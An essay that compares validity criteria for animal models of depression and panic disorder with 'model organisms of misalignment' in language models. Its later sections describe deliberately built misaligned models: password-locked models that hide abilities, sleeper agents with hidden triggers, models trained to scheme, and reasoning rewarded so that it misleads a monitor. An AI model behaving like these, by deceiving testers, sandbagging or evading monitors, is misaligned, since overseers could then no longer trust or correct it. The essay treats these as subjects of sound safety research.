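# Validity criteria for animal models beyond face, construct and predictive validity, applied to misaligned language models

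## The three classic criteria and the use of deliberately misaligned models

An animal model of a mental disorder is an animal, together with the procedure that alters it, that researchers study to learn about a condition in another species, usually humans. For example, researchers may study depression using a rat that has lived through weeks of unpredictable stress. They use validity criteria to judge how far a finding in the animal holds for the human disorder. *The validity of animal models of depression* (Willner, 1984) set out the three criteria that most of the field still uses. A model has face validity if the animal looks as if it has the disorder, construct validity if the model is based on a sound theory of the disorder, and predictive validity if treatments that work in patients also work in the animal. Later papers, especially *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric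 disorders* (Belzung and Lemoine, 2011), split these into finer criteria.

Artificial intelligence researchers face a similar problem of inference when they deliberately make language models misbehave to learn how misbehaviour might arise in deployed systems. No published study appears to score such models on the psychiatric criteria, so applying the criteria to them is an interpretation. It is useful only if it helps researchers distinguish questions they would otherwise confuse.

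### Why the inference needs criteria of its own

Researchers use animals because they can do so little with patients. Nestler and Hyman (2010), in *Animal Models of Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, attributed slow progress largely to the brain's complexity and to the ethical and practical difficulty of examining it in living people. They noted that the main classes of psychiatric drugs still act on targets that scientists identified by studying drugs found before 1960. Katz (1981), in *Animal Models and Human Depressive Disorders*, listed the advantages of laboratory animals: control over their genes and life history, lives short enough to follow across generations, direct access to the brain, and savings in money and time.

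Belzung and Lemoine distinguish internal validity, which concerns whether an experiment is sound in itself (reproducible, randomised, blinded), from external validity, which concerns whether its result applies beyond the sample. Internal validity matters in every experimental science, but external validity is a special concern for animal work because the result has to carry over from one species to another. Researchers rely on an argument by analogy. They observe that a rat and a patient are alike in some respects and conclude that they are alike in a further one, and the conclusion is only as good as the likeness it is based on. If both have lost weight, for example, that is a reason to expect one drug to help both only if the weight loss has a similar source in each.

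Human psychiatric disorders are also an unreliable standard for comparison. Nobody can establish that a mouse has symptoms such as guilt or delusions. Under the American diagnostic manual that Nestler and Hyman discuss, two people can both have major depression without sharing a single symptom. For example, one may sleep badly, be agitated and lose weight, while the other sleeps too much, is slowed down and gains weight.

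In 1964 Janssen proposed the earliest list of criteria, which had little to do with any disorder and instead covered laboratory procedures that screen drugs. Its eight criteria included speed, simplicity and reproducibility. Later authors usually credit McKinney and Bunney (1969) with the first criteria for animal models of disorders, and they usually list four: the model should resemble the disorder in its cause, symptoms, biochemistry and response to treatment. Katz gave that list in 1981 and Willner repeated it in 1984. Belzung and Lemoine went back to the original article and found a different list, which consisted of similar symptoms, observable and measurable changes in behaviour, agreement between observers, similar response to treatment, and reproducibility, but not similarity of cause. Abramson and Seligman added cause and prevention in 1977. They also asked whether a model describes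 a whole disorder or only a subgroup of it, a question that later authors dropped. Miller, Rosellini and Seligman (1985), in *Learned Helplessness and Depression*, used much the same scheme when they compared the symptoms, cause, cure and prevention of the human disorder with those of their own animal model.

### Willner's criteria, tried on learned helplessness

The learned helplessness model illustrates Willner's criteria well. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts the original experiment of the 1960s. Dogs in one group received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog in the first and received the same shocks at the same times, but had no control over them. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs were placed in a box where they could end a shock by jumping over a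 low hurdle. The dogs that had had control and the dogs that had never been shocked learned this easily, but the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn it. Seligman and Maier inferred that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) explains the corresponding theory of depression, which holds that people become depressed because they believe they are helpless.

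Willner reviewed eighteen models of depression and set five conditions for each of his three criteria. For predictive validity, (1) known antidepressant treatments should relieve the animals, (2) these treatments should be of pharmacologically different types, (3) every treatment that works in patients should work in the animals, (4) treatments that fail in patients should fail in the animals, and (5) the drugs that are most potent in patients should be most potent in the animals. Learned helplessness did well. Four to seven days of treatment with any of the main families of antidepressants, or with electroconvulsive shock, reversed it. Antipsychotics, stimulants, sedatives and anti-anxiety drugs, which do not relieve depression, did not. However, nobody had tested antihistamines or long courses of anticholinergic drugs, which give false positives in other models, and the antidepressants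 tested differed too little in clinical potency for the fifth condition to apply.

The conditions for face validity are harder to meet. Antidepressants should work only, or work better, over a long course, as they do in patients. The animals should resemble patients in several respects, which should be specific to depression and occur together in some real subgroup of depressed people. The animals should also show only features that clinicians see in patients. Helpless animals look convincing at first, because they move less, eat less, lose weight, fight less and perform poorly for rewards. Willner saw this range of symptoms as a problem, since it raised the question of which depressed patients the animals resembled. Their passivity fits bipolar depression best. But bipolar depression belongs to a class of depressions defined as not responding to psychological and social help, whereas a helpless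 animal recovers if an experimenter forces it to discover that its own responses end the shock. Uncontrollable shock also makes animals anxious, and patients with this kind of depression are not typically anxious, while anxious depressed patients are not typically passive. The animals' combination of symptoms therefore did not match any group of patients.

For construct validity, researchers should be able to interpret unambiguously both the animal's behaviour and the feature of depression it represents. The two should be homologous, meaning versions of the same underlying trait in different species, and the feature should have an established empirical and theoretical relation to depression. The construct validity of the learned helplessness model depended on three assumptions: that uncontrollable shock makes animals helpless, that uncontrollable events produce the same state in people, and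 that helplessness is the central symptom of depression. Willner judged that experiments had not settled whether the animals were helpless, that the evidence about people was weaker still, and that the link with depression "remains elusive".

He gave learned helplessness four points out of nine, one of the four highest totals among the eighteen models, but still classed it as "problematic". The two verdicts are compatible because a model can score points on one criterion while there are serious doubts about it on another. The total also does not show which experiments the model is fit for.

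### What "construct validity" and "predictive validity" have meant

Most later authors kept Willner's names for the criteria but disagreed about what they covered, most of all about construct validity. Willner's own discussion of construct validity included the cause of the disorder, the process behind the symptoms and the theory of which symptoms are central. Geyer and Markou, in *Animal Models of Psychiatric Disorders*, took the term from psychological testing, where it means how accurately a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and they gave the cause a separate criterion called etiological validity. Nestler and Hyman combined the two as "construct (or etiologic) validity", by which they meant how relevant the method of making the model is to the disease. Ideally, that method would recreate in the animal the process that causes the disease in people. Sarter and Bruno, whom Belzung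 and Lemoine quote, instead wanted a theory of the mechanism of the human disorder, mapped onto a theory of the animal's behaviour.

The same helpless rats raise a different question under each definition.

| Construct validity as defined by | What a researcher would have to find out about learned helplessness |
|---|---|
| Willner | Whether the animals and depressed people are helpless in the same sense, and whether helplessness is central to depression |
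| Geyer and Markou | Whether failure to escape measures helplessness or only a learned habit of keeping still |
| Nestler and Hyman | Whether uncontrollable stress is a cause of depression in people |

The answers can differ. Geyer and Markou thought that animals in these experiments learn both helplessness and inactivity, and that most of the experiments confound the two. They also thought there was very little evidence of learned helplessness in depressed people. On cause, Nestler and Hyman pointed out that stress contributes to many disorders and that most people who experience it stay well. A reader told only that the model has "weak construct validity" cannot tell which of these criticisms is meant.

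The later history of learned helplessness gives a stronger reason to assess cause and mechanism separately. Baratta and colleagues, two of whom devised the original theory, now hold that it was backwards. In their account, prolonged shock by itself activates serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, and this makes the animal passive. The animal can learn that it has control, which circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect, and these circuits then damp the brainstem response. The evidence is good, at least in rats. Destroying the dorsal raphe nucleus prevents the effect of inescapable shock, and activating its serotonin cells with a drug produces the same behaviour in rats that have not been shocked. So for decades researchers could reliably cause the behaviour while being wrong about its mechanism. Conversely, the drug-treated rats share the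 mechanism with the shocked rats but not the cause. A single rating for construct validity could not have recorded either of these differences between cause and mechanism.

Predictive validity has a narrow sense and a broad one. Willner's conditions all concern treatment, and Nestler and Hyman likewise used the term to mean that a model's response to treatments predicts their effects in people. Geyer and Markou considered this usage correct but too limited. They held that a model has predictive validity if its behaviour allows any prediction about the condition in humans, including what makes it better or worse.

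Each sense has a drawback. Researchers who validate a test against known drugs tend to find more drugs of the same kind. Katz described this circularity in 1981, noting that such tests lose their usefulness as researchers move from relatives of known drugs to new classes, where a screening test would be most valuable. The broad sense avoids this problem but puts quite different discoveries under one label. For example, finding that the same stress brings on a condition in rats and in people does not show that the same drug relieves it in both, because a treatment may work on a condition regardless of its cause.

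Authors also disagreed about which criterion matters most. Geyer and Markou held that a model needs only reliability and predictive validity before researchers start using it. Sarter and Bruno ranked construct validity well above face and predictive validity. Belzung and Lemoine suspected that part of this disagreement came from differing definitions of the criteria, and proposed nine narrower criteria to replace the three.

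### Language models and deliberate misalignment

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is to follow. It does this using its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the weights in small steps to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

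A prompt is the text that someone gives the model when using it. It affects what the model writes but, unlike training, doesn't change the model's weights. This difference is easy to miss when researchers say that something "triggers" misbehaviour, because both training and a phrase in a prompt can do so.

A language model is misaligned when its behavior or goals conflict with what its developers and users intend, or with human interests more widely. For example, it might write sabotaged code or deceive the people who test it. In August 2023, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic complained in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that there was hardly any strong evidence about the failures that worried them most. The main one was a model that performs well in training so that it will be deployed and can then pursue some other goal. They therefore proposed producing such failures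 deliberately in the laboratory and making this a regular branch of alignment research, which it became. A later review of the proposal said it described a kind of experiment that had since proved very fruitful, although another reader doubted that model organisms, at least in their early stages, give particularly strong evidence of what will happen outside the laboratory.

A model organism of misalignment is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained or altered to show a misaligned behaviour they want to study. The model they start from is called the base model. The model organism stands in for a target, which is misalignment arising in an AI system that developers would deploy.

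The term "model organism" comes from biology, where it usually means a species around which biologists have built up shared methods and resources, and from which they hope to draw conclusions about many others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list in 2000 that included the mouse, the fruit fly and the zebrafish. The misaligned language model is closer to what the encyclopedia calls a surrogate, an organism that stands in for a specific target and so has to respond to manipulation as the target would. An animal model of depression is one example.

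Clinicians can examine depressed patients, but in 2023 AI researchers had no accepted case of the deception that concerned Hubinger and colleagues against which to compare a model organism. However, AI researchers who suspect that a certain training process causes trouble can run something like that process themselves, while psychiatrists cannot recreate a patient's childhood.

### What different model organisms are for

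Geyer and Markou held that the purpose of an animal model determines the criteria it must meet. The same is true of model organisms, which researchers build for different reasons. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms.

Worst-case organisms are used to stress-test safety methods. Researchers may train a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and then test whether their elicitation methods can uncover it. Sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular cue appears, test alignment training in the same way. Researchers reason that a method that copes with an organism harder than the real case will also cope with the real case. One reader objected that "hope" was the right word for this, and that a model organism can show that a failure exists but can never rule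 one out. Ward replied that researchers should have good reason to believe the organism is harder. That is fair, though the test itself can't supply that reason. Worst-case organisms resemble the drug screens used in psychiatry, which Willner thought should be judged by different criteria from models. Such organisms need not look like the target or arise as it would.

Researchers use natural organisms to study how misalignment arises. They change a training process in a way that could plausibly happen and observe what follows. Ward's main example is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples such as insecure code. Another example is rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good to a monitor, then checking whether that reasoning still gives the monitor any useful information.

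Constructed organisms are attempts to build the feared system directly, by whatever training works. Researchers have trained a model on a specification that tells it to scheme, and have trained others on false facts to study how a system with those beliefs would act. No company would train a product like this. Ward's remedy is to build several organisms by independent methods, because a behaviour that appears in all of them is less likely to be an accident of one method. Readers of the post asked how this type differs from worst-case organisms, which are also trained directly for the property researchers want. A worst-case organism has to be difficult to handle, whereas a constructed one has to behave as the real system would.

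Another commenter on Ward's post proposed a division closer to genetics. Geneticists make a knockout, an animal in which one gene no longer works, to find out what the gene does. The counterpart is a language model that has missed one part of the usual training, such as a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The commenter called Ward's constructed type a "trait model", because researchers give the model a trait in order to study it. This proposal would leave the term "model organism" to ordinary models, trained the way companies actually train them, much as biologists apply it to the ordinary laboratory mouse. Ward preferred to count knockouts as natural organisms because they too show what a training process does.

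In a knockout study, researchers change the training and observe the resulting behaviour, which gives them evidence about what causes it. To build a trait model, they choose a behaviour and look for training that produces it. If they succeed, they have shown that a model can have the trait, but not that ordinary training would ever produce it. They can then study how the model acts and whether safety methods detect the trait.

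## Belzung and Lemoine's nine criteria

Catherine Belzung, a behavioural neuroscientist, and Maël Lemoine, a philosopher of biomedical science, based their 2011 revision of Willner's criteria on the idea that an animal model is a process as well as an animal. A depressed patient was once well, and comparing only a sick rat with a sick patient leaves out how each became ill. They therefore divided the course of a disorder into stages, matched the stages in the animal with those in people, and gave each match its own criterion.

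### The stages of a disorder

The process starts with what Belzung and Lemoine call the initial organism, whose workings depend mainly on its genes. Early influences, such as poor maternal care, can turn it into a vulnerable organism, which is not ill but is more likely to become so. Belzung and Lemoine thought these influences act mainly through epigenetic changes, lasting chemical changes that affect how active genes are without altering the genes themselves. In adulthood, a triggering factor such as prolonged stress turns the vulnerable organism into a pathological one, which has behavioural symptoms and biological markers that a clinician or an experimenter can observe. Some animals are already vulnerable because of their genes, so the experimenter only has to supply the trigger.

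In this account, the mechanism of the disorder is whatever distinguishes the pathological organism from the initial one. This definition is broad, since a stressed rat will differ from an unstressed one in many ways unrelated to its symptoms.

An effective drug returns the pathological organism to the vulnerable state, so the symptoms lessen but the predisposition remains. Belzung and Lemoine speculated that later treatments might remove the vulnerability too. Mice that are vulnerable to defeat by other mice have raised levels of histone deacetylase 2, an enzyme that affects gene activity. A drug that inhibits enzymes of this kind has antidepressant-like effects in mice.

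### The theory behind the stages

The stages come from the diathesis-stress theory, in which a diathesis is a predisposition to illness. *Patterns of stressful life events and polygenic scores for five mental disorders* (2024) describes it as the dominant theory of what causes depression. The theory is meant to explain why severe stress makes some people depressed and leaves others well. Arnau-Soler, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of the diathesis-stress model for depression in Generation Scotland*, state it as follows. Everyone has some degree of predisposition, and symptoms appear once a person passes a threshold. Whether someone passes it depends on an interaction between predisposition and stress, so that the two together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. In simplified form, the equation they tested was

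depression = β₀ + β₁G + β₂S + β₃(G × S)

where *G* is a score for genetic risk and *S* is the number of recent stressful events. If β₁ and β₂ are positive, genes and stress each matter. The theory in this form also needs β₃ to be positive.

The evidence for β₃ is weak. Among 4,919 people in Scotland, the genetic score explained 0.64% of the variation in depressive symptoms and stressful events explained 4.91%. The interaction explained 0.08% and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Illius, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *The predictive value of polygenic risk scores for depression in gene-environment interaction*, reviewed 56 studies and found mixed results. The interactions that studies did find were small, and most came from samples of more than 40,000 people. *Polygenic scores in the study of gene–environment interplay and stress-related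 psychopathology* (2026) describes a Danish study of about 36,000 people in which 8.1% of those with the highest genetic scores had depression by age 30, compared with 2.7% of those with the lowest. The study found no interaction between the genetic score and any single non-genetic risk factor.

These results weaken the equation more than they weaken Belzung and Lemoine's stages. The stages require only that some causes leave an organism susceptible and that others later bring on the illness. If illness begins at a threshold, this can happen even when the effects of the two kinds of cause simply add together, because an organism that starts closer to the threshold needs less stress to cross it.

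Illius and colleagues report that in a considerable number of studies, people's exposure to adversity depended partly on their genetic risk, so predisposition and trigger are not independent in people. This finding is more awkward for animal models, in which the two are usually independent because the experimenter decides which animals to stress.

### The definitions

Belzung and Lemoine proposed five major criteria: homological, pathogenic, mechanistic, face and predictive validity. They divided each except mechanistic validity in two, making nine criteria in all. For each one, researchers compare something in the animal with its counterpart in people.

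| Major criterion | Criterion | In the animal | In people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homological | Species validity | The species chosen | The human species |
| Homological | Strain validity | The strain chosen, with its inherited tendencies | The genetic predisposition that contributes to the disorder |
| Pathogenic | Ontopathogenic validity | Early influences that turn an initial organism into a vulnerable one | Early influences that make people vulnerable |
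| Pathogenic | Triggering validity | Adult influences that turn an initial or vulnerable organism into a pathological one | Adult influences that bring on the disorder |
| Mechanistic | Mechanistic validity | The cognitive or neurobiological process that produces the observable effects | The known or presumed process that produces them in patients |
| Face | Ethological validity | Behaviour | Behavioural symptoms |
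| Face | Biomarker validity | Measurable biological signs | Biological signs associated with the disorder |
| Predictive | Induction validity | The relation between the trigger and the observable effects | The same relation in people |
| Predictive | Remission validity | The relation between a treatment and the observable effects | The same relation in patients |

Belzung and Lemoine divide predictive validity into induction validity, which concerns the onset of the disorder, and remission validity, which concerns its treatment. A reader who knows Willner's criteria will expect predictive validity to be only about drugs.

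Homological validity depends on the research question. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a poor choice for studying how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, shrinks in depression, but a better one for studying how stress affects basic serotonin processes. Suitability also varies between strains of the same species. Rats of the Flinders Sensitive Line are more suitable for modelling depression than rats of the Flinders Resistant Line because they are prone to depressive-like states.

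### Causes that mean the same thing to the organism

Belzung and Lemoine required the causes in an animal model to mean to the animal what the human causes mean to people, even if they differ physically. Requiring identical causes would rule out nearly every model, since events such as divorce or redundancy can't be reproduced in rats. In Belzung and Lemoine's example, a cat frightens a rodent and a white bear frightens a person. The two animals are physically different, but each is a threat to the one who meets it. Conversely, the same physical stimulus can mean different things to different species.

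Belzung and Lemoine applied the same principle to what researchers observe. A rodent's nest building can stand for a person's daily activities. Biological markers need to match in function, so corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents, can stand for cortisol in people.

This is sensible, but researchers then need to find out what a stimulus means to an animal, and Belzung and Lemoine do not explain how. If researchers infer the meaning only from the animal's reaction, for example by concluding that a cat is a threat because the rat freezes, they are judging the cause by its effect and can no longer assess triggering validity separately from induction validity. They need some independent evidence, such as the fact that cats hunt rodents.

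### Whether the cause is alike, and whether it has the same effect

Triggering validity requires the disorder to have the same cause in the model as in people. If prolonged stress brings on depression in people, stressing adult rats gives a model triggering validity, but removing a gene does not. Induction validity concerns the effects of that cause. If prolonged stress changes the same biological markers in rats as in people, the model may have good induction validity. Belzung and Lemoine add that the relation between cause and effect should have the same shape in both species. If an animal's response grows in proportion to the strength of the stimulus, the response in people should too.

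Belzung and Lemoine illustrated induction validity with panic disorder, in which people have repeated sudden attacks of intense fear along with bodily symptoms such as breathlessness. Clinicians can provoke an attack with an infusion of sodium lactate or with caffeine. In 2011 scientists knew little about the neurobiology of panic disorder, so building an animal model with the right mechanism was hard. Reproducing the relation between the trigger and the attack was much easier.

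The example has held up well. Vollmer, Strawn and Sah (2015) report in *Acid–base dysregulation and chemosensory mechanisms in panic disorder* that attacks provoked by lactate closely resemble spontaneous ones, and that the infusion provokes them in people with panic disorder but not in people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Fifteen years after Belzung and Lemoine's paper, it is still unclear how the infusion does this. One idea is that lactate makes the brain more acidic. But Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Lactate and panic across infusion and exercise contexts*, describe a randomised study in which sodium lactate and a concentrated salt solution provoked panic at similar rates, although lactate made the blood more alkaline and salt made it slightly more acidic. They also describe 24 patients who exercised until their blood lactate was higher than infusions usually make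 it, and only one had a panic attack.

Experiments on rats show why the cause and its effect need separate criteria. Vollmer and colleagues report that lactate alone does not produce panic-like behaviour in rats, but it does after experimenters weaken inhibitory signalling in a part of the hypothalamus that helps control the body's response to threat. The rats' blood pressure and heart rate then rise, they breathe faster and behave more anxiously, and an anti-panic drug counteracts these effects. Prepared and unprepared rats receive the same infusion that patients do, so the trigger is equally similar in both groups, but only the prepared rats respond as patients do. The unprepared rats are more like healthy volunteers, who panic much less often.

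Caffeine's effect on anxiety depends on the dose. In *Acute effects of 150 mg caffeine on subjective, physiological, and behavioral components*, Hoppe, Björkstrand and colleagues (2025) cite their earlier meta-analysis, in which 400 to 750 mg of caffeine, roughly four cups of coffee or more, provoked panic attacks in about half of people with panic disorder and 2% of healthy people. In their own trial, they gave 150 mg to 29 patients and 53 healthy people, none of whom normally consumed much caffeine. Neither group felt more anxious than on placebo, and only one patient had a panic attack. A rat that became anxious after a very small amount of caffeine would not reproduce the human relation between dose and anxiety, even though the trigger was the same substance.

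Belzung and Lemoine define a triggering factor as something that turns an initial or vulnerable organism into a pathological one. In their example, lactate provokes a panic attack in someone who already has panic disorder. This is the onset of an episode, rather than the onset of illness that their definition describes. Researchers using the criterion need to say which they mean, because an animal model could reproduce one and not the other.

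### Mechanisms, markers and removal of the olfactory bulbs

Biomarkers and mechanisms are easy to confuse because both are biological. A biomarker is a sign that researchers measure, such as the level of cortisol in the blood. A mechanism is the process that produces the signs and symptoms. In depression, one candidate is a failure of the feedback that normally restrains the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, the hormone system that releases cortisol. Belzung and Lemoine also include in the mechanism whatever effective treatments act on.

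An animal model can share a disease's mechanism without sharing its symptoms or biological markers, because the mechanism interacts with many other processes in the body. Even if a mouse and a patient had exactly the same impairment of the serotonin system, their symptoms and markers might differ. A model can also share a marker without sharing the mechanism. In one model of depression, experimenters give mice corticosterone for a long period. These mice have high levels of the hormone because they received it, so the high levels don't establish whether their own regulation has failed.

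Belzung and Lemoine's main example of a model with mechanistic but not induction validity is bulbectomy, the surgical removal of a rodent's olfactory bulbs, which process signals from the nose. The operation changes brain regions connected to the bulbs, and the two credited the model with mechanistic validity because they considered these changes close to those in depressed patients. They denied it induction validity on the ground that losing the sense of smell does not make people depressed.

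That reason no longer looks adequate. A 2022 review, *Olfactory loss is a predisposing factor for depression*, lists many studies linking a poor sense of smell to depression. In one, adults with an impaired sense of smell were more likely to develop depressive symptoms five to ten years later, but adults who began with depressive symptoms were no more likely than others to lose their sense of smell. In *Symptoms of depression change with olfactory function*, Sabiniewicz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested 171 people twice, on average 11 months apart. Most had an impaired sense of smell at the start, and those whose smell improved more tended to become less depressed. These findings are correlations, but they are evidence against the claim that smell has no bearing on depression.

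They do not establish the model's induction validity, though. *Sadness might isolate you in a non-smelling world* reports that animals do not develop depression-like symptoms when they lose their sense of smell through peripheral damage that spares the olfactory bulbs. More likely, surgery on the bulbs causes the symptoms by disrupting a brain circuit and releasing the amygdala, a region involved in fear, from inhibition. If so, the trigger in the rat is a brain injury, and people who merely cannot smell are the wrong comparison, whether or not they become depressed. To establish induction validity, researchers would need to know what comparable damage to the bulbs does to people.

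The claim of mechanistic validity is also open to doubt. In *The Olfactory Bulbectomy Model of Depression*, Coppola (2025) writes that bulbectomy and other models of depression have a "legion" of physiological and biochemical consequences. With so many, a few would probably resemble depression by chance. Belzung and Lemoine defined mechanistic validity as similarity between the mechanism in the animal and the one in people, but when they applied it to existing models, they treated it as met wherever the procedure had made the animal's cognitive or biological processes pathological. That is a weaker standard, because a process can be disturbed differently in a rat than in a patient.

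### Models that reproduce part of the process

Most of the models Belzung and Lemoine examined are strong at one stage but are weak at others or do not address them. In a common version of maternal separation, experimenters take rat pups from their mother for three hours a day during their first two weeks. As adults these rats show depressive-like behaviour and an overactive hormonal stress system. Researchers have linked the loss of a parent in childhood to depression and to altered stress hormones in adults, so the model has good ontopathogenic validity. Belzung and Lemoine rated its triggering validity as poor, because the separation happens early and does not directly bring on a depressive episode. Yet the adult rats apparently need no further trigger to show depressive-like behaviour, although in the staged account separation should only have made them vulnerable. Either the separation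 does more than create vulnerability, or the tests are stressful enough to act as the trigger.

In unpredictable chronic mild stress, experimenters subject adult rodents to a long, changing series of minor stressors, which gives the model triggering validity. Using BALB/c mice adds some strain validity, because they carry gene variants that make them sensitive to stress, and some ontopathogenic validity, because the mothers give poor care. The model then reproduces more of the human process, but the experimenter cannot tell whether the genes or the poor mothering made the mice vulnerable, because the two occur together. Raising the pups with mothers of another strain would help to separate the two effects.

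The forced swim test is much simpler. Experimenters put a rodent in water it cannot escape and measure how long it struggles. Belzung and Lemoine rated the test's ethological validity as moderate, because it reproduces a single symptom, resignation. It has no mechanistic validity, because nothing has made the animal ill before the test. They first rated it highly on treatment, because its purpose is to identify antidepressants. Later they listed it among the procedures that can fail on remission validity, because drugs sometimes work in it after one or a few doses, whereas patients must take them for a long time. The two assessments differ because the test can identify which drugs work without reproducing how patients respond to them. Only a similar response counts under the definition in the table.

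A genetic knockout can itself determine whether a treatment works. Some antidepressants block the noradrenaline transporter, a protein that returns the chemical messenger noradrenaline to the nerve cells that released it. A mouse bred without the transporter may not respond to these drugs because it lacks their target. Belzung and Lemoine concluded that such a mouse is a model of a faulty transporter, not of depression. The study they cite, by Cryan and colleagues in 2004, actually used mice that lack noradrenaline itself, but the argument is the same. The knockout removes something the drug needs, so the drug's failure is weak evidence about whether the mouse's other symptoms resemble those of patients.

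The corticosterone model fits the stages less easily. Experimenters give the hormone to adult animals, so it is not an early influence. Yet it resembles a source of vulnerability, because in people, long periods of high cortisol, as in Cushing's syndrome, make depressive episodes more likely. Belzung and Lemoine wrote that the model partly meets "the etiological validity criterion", but none of their nine criteria has that name. The slip points to a gap, since none of the nine covers vulnerability that develops in adulthood.

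### What changed from Willner's criteria

Belzung and Lemoine changed construct validity the most. They divided its contents among strain, ontopathogenic, triggering and mechanistic validity because they considered these very different. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, still defines construct validity in the older way, as a match in "etiological factors, precipitating conditions, or underlying neurobiological alterations". These three parts correspond closely to ontopathogenic, triggering and mechanistic validity, but the "or" means that a model can meet the definition by matching on any one of them.

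Ethological validity is close to Willner's face validity, but it also covers the course of the disorder. A model of bipolar disorder, for instance, should alternate between manic and depressive-like states. Willner's 1984 criteria did not list biomarkers separately, although he later included them under face validity. Remission validity largely matches the version of predictive validity in his later papers, which covered treatments other than drugs. It also includes his requirement about long courses of antidepressants, which he had placed under face validity.

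Species validity and induction validity have no explicit counterpart in Willner's list. Belzung and Lemoine say that cognitive mechanisms have none either, but this is hard to accept. Willner's assessment of learned helplessness depended on a clearly cognitive mechanism, namely whether the animals had come to believe that their actions made no difference.

The nine criteria also omit Willner's requirement that the modelled feature have an established relation to depression. A rat's disturbed sleep could closely match that of patients in its causes, mechanism and treatment, and researchers could rate the model highly on every criterion without asking whether disturbed sleep is central to depression or incidental to it. Belzung and Lemoine acknowledge that they dropped this requirement but do not defend the decision, and in practice they still relied on it. When they compared the ethological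 validity of different models, they gave more weight to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, than to irritability or anxiety, because they considered it more essential to depression. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about the disorder and should be made explicit rather than folded into a rating for resemblance.

Belzung and Lemoine also left out Willner's concern with whether a brain change is related to a symptom in the same way in the animal and in humans. Their definition of mechanistic validity covers part of this, since it refers to the process that produces the observable effects. But a researcher could find the same brain change and the same symptom in a rat and a patient without knowing whether the change causes the symptom in both.

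### Ratings without a scoring procedure

Belzung and Lemoine describe models as scoring high, moderately or low, but they give no procedure for assigning the scores. They say this further step would require mathematical tools and more attention to what researchers want a model for. Someone looking for new drugs might care most about remission validity, while someone studying the causes of illness might care more about the mechanism. They also hold that researchers should weigh a model's validity against the suffering it causes the animals. They limit the scheme to disorders. Pathogenic validity, for example, may not apply to a model of normal anxiety, because there may be no illness whose causes researchers could compare.

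The framework has no scoring procedure, so users can't tell how much a vulnerable strain adds to a stress experiment, or whether a good match in treatment makes up for a poor match in cause. It is better suited to describing a model's strengths and weaknesses one by one than to ranking models.

Later authors have used it in that way. *A Baldwin interpretation of adult hippocampal neurogenesis* (2021) considers only mechanistic validity and judges it reasonably good for animal studies of how new neurons form in the adult hippocampus. Lemoine returned to the difficulty of applying animal results to people in *Extrapolation from animal model of depressive disorders* (2015). The most practical use is in *Enlightened*, a 2021 review that applies the five major criteria to animal models of bipolar disorder. The review notes that existing models had largely left out seasonal changes in day length,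 a well-established trigger for people at risk of the disorder. Those models also all used nocturnal mice or rats, which makes the trigger harder to add.

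## Pathogenic validity: how a language model comes to be misaligned

Belzung and Lemoine judge pathogenic validity separately for the early causes that create vulnerability and the later ones that bring on the disorder. To do the same for a language model, researchers first have to decide which parts of its training count as early and which as late.

### The stages of a language model's training

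A language model's architecture, the fixed design of the network that holds the weights, is the nearest counterpart of an animal's genes. Before training, the weights are random numbers and the network produces gibberish. Pretraining corresponds to the early environment, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correspond to events in adulthood.

| Stage in an animal | Counterpart in a language model |
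|---|---|
| Initial organism | The architecture with its starting weights |
| Early influences | The text used in pretraining |
| Vulnerable organism | A pretrained model that later training can easily make misaligned |
| Triggering factor | A later training event that makes it misaligned |
| Pathological organism | The misaligned model |
| Symptoms and biological markers | Behaviour in use, and measurable signs inside the network |

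Pretraining shapes a language model far more than infancy shapes a rat. It gives the model nearly all its abilities, including its command of language, so the untrained network is useless as a healthy comparison. Researchers have to compare a model organism with its base model instead. In most experiments, the base model is one that a company has released, and the researchers had no control over its pretraining. They are like someone who buys adult rats without knowing how the breeder raised them. The scheme allows for such experiments, but they provide no evidence about early causes.

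A language model also has no clear adulthood. Every stage of training changes the weights through the same kind of small steps, and many developers add a stage called midtraining, in which they train a nearly finished base model on more documents of a chosen kind. It therefore seems best to define an early cause by its role, as something that comes before the trigger and changes how the model responds to it.

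### Training triggers and prompt triggers

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses "trigger" for a feature of a prompt that brings out misaligned answers in a model that otherwise behaves well. One example is an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. A Jerusalem Post report on tests of Anthropic's models used the word for a situation described to the model, such as the prospect of its replacement. One could just as naturally say that fine-tuning on insecure code triggers misalignment, but fine-tuning is a very different kind of event.

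A training trigger is a training event that makes a model misaligned by changing its weights. A prompt trigger is an input that brings out a behaviour without changing the weights. Neither name is standard, but the distinction affects what an experiment is evidence of.

A training trigger matches what Belzung and Lemoine meant more closely than a prompt trigger does, because their triggering factor transforms the organism. A rat that has been through weeks of stress remains changed after the stress stops. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on insecure code keeps its new weights in every later conversation. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it is more like an infusion of lactate, which provokes an attack in someone who already has panic disorder.

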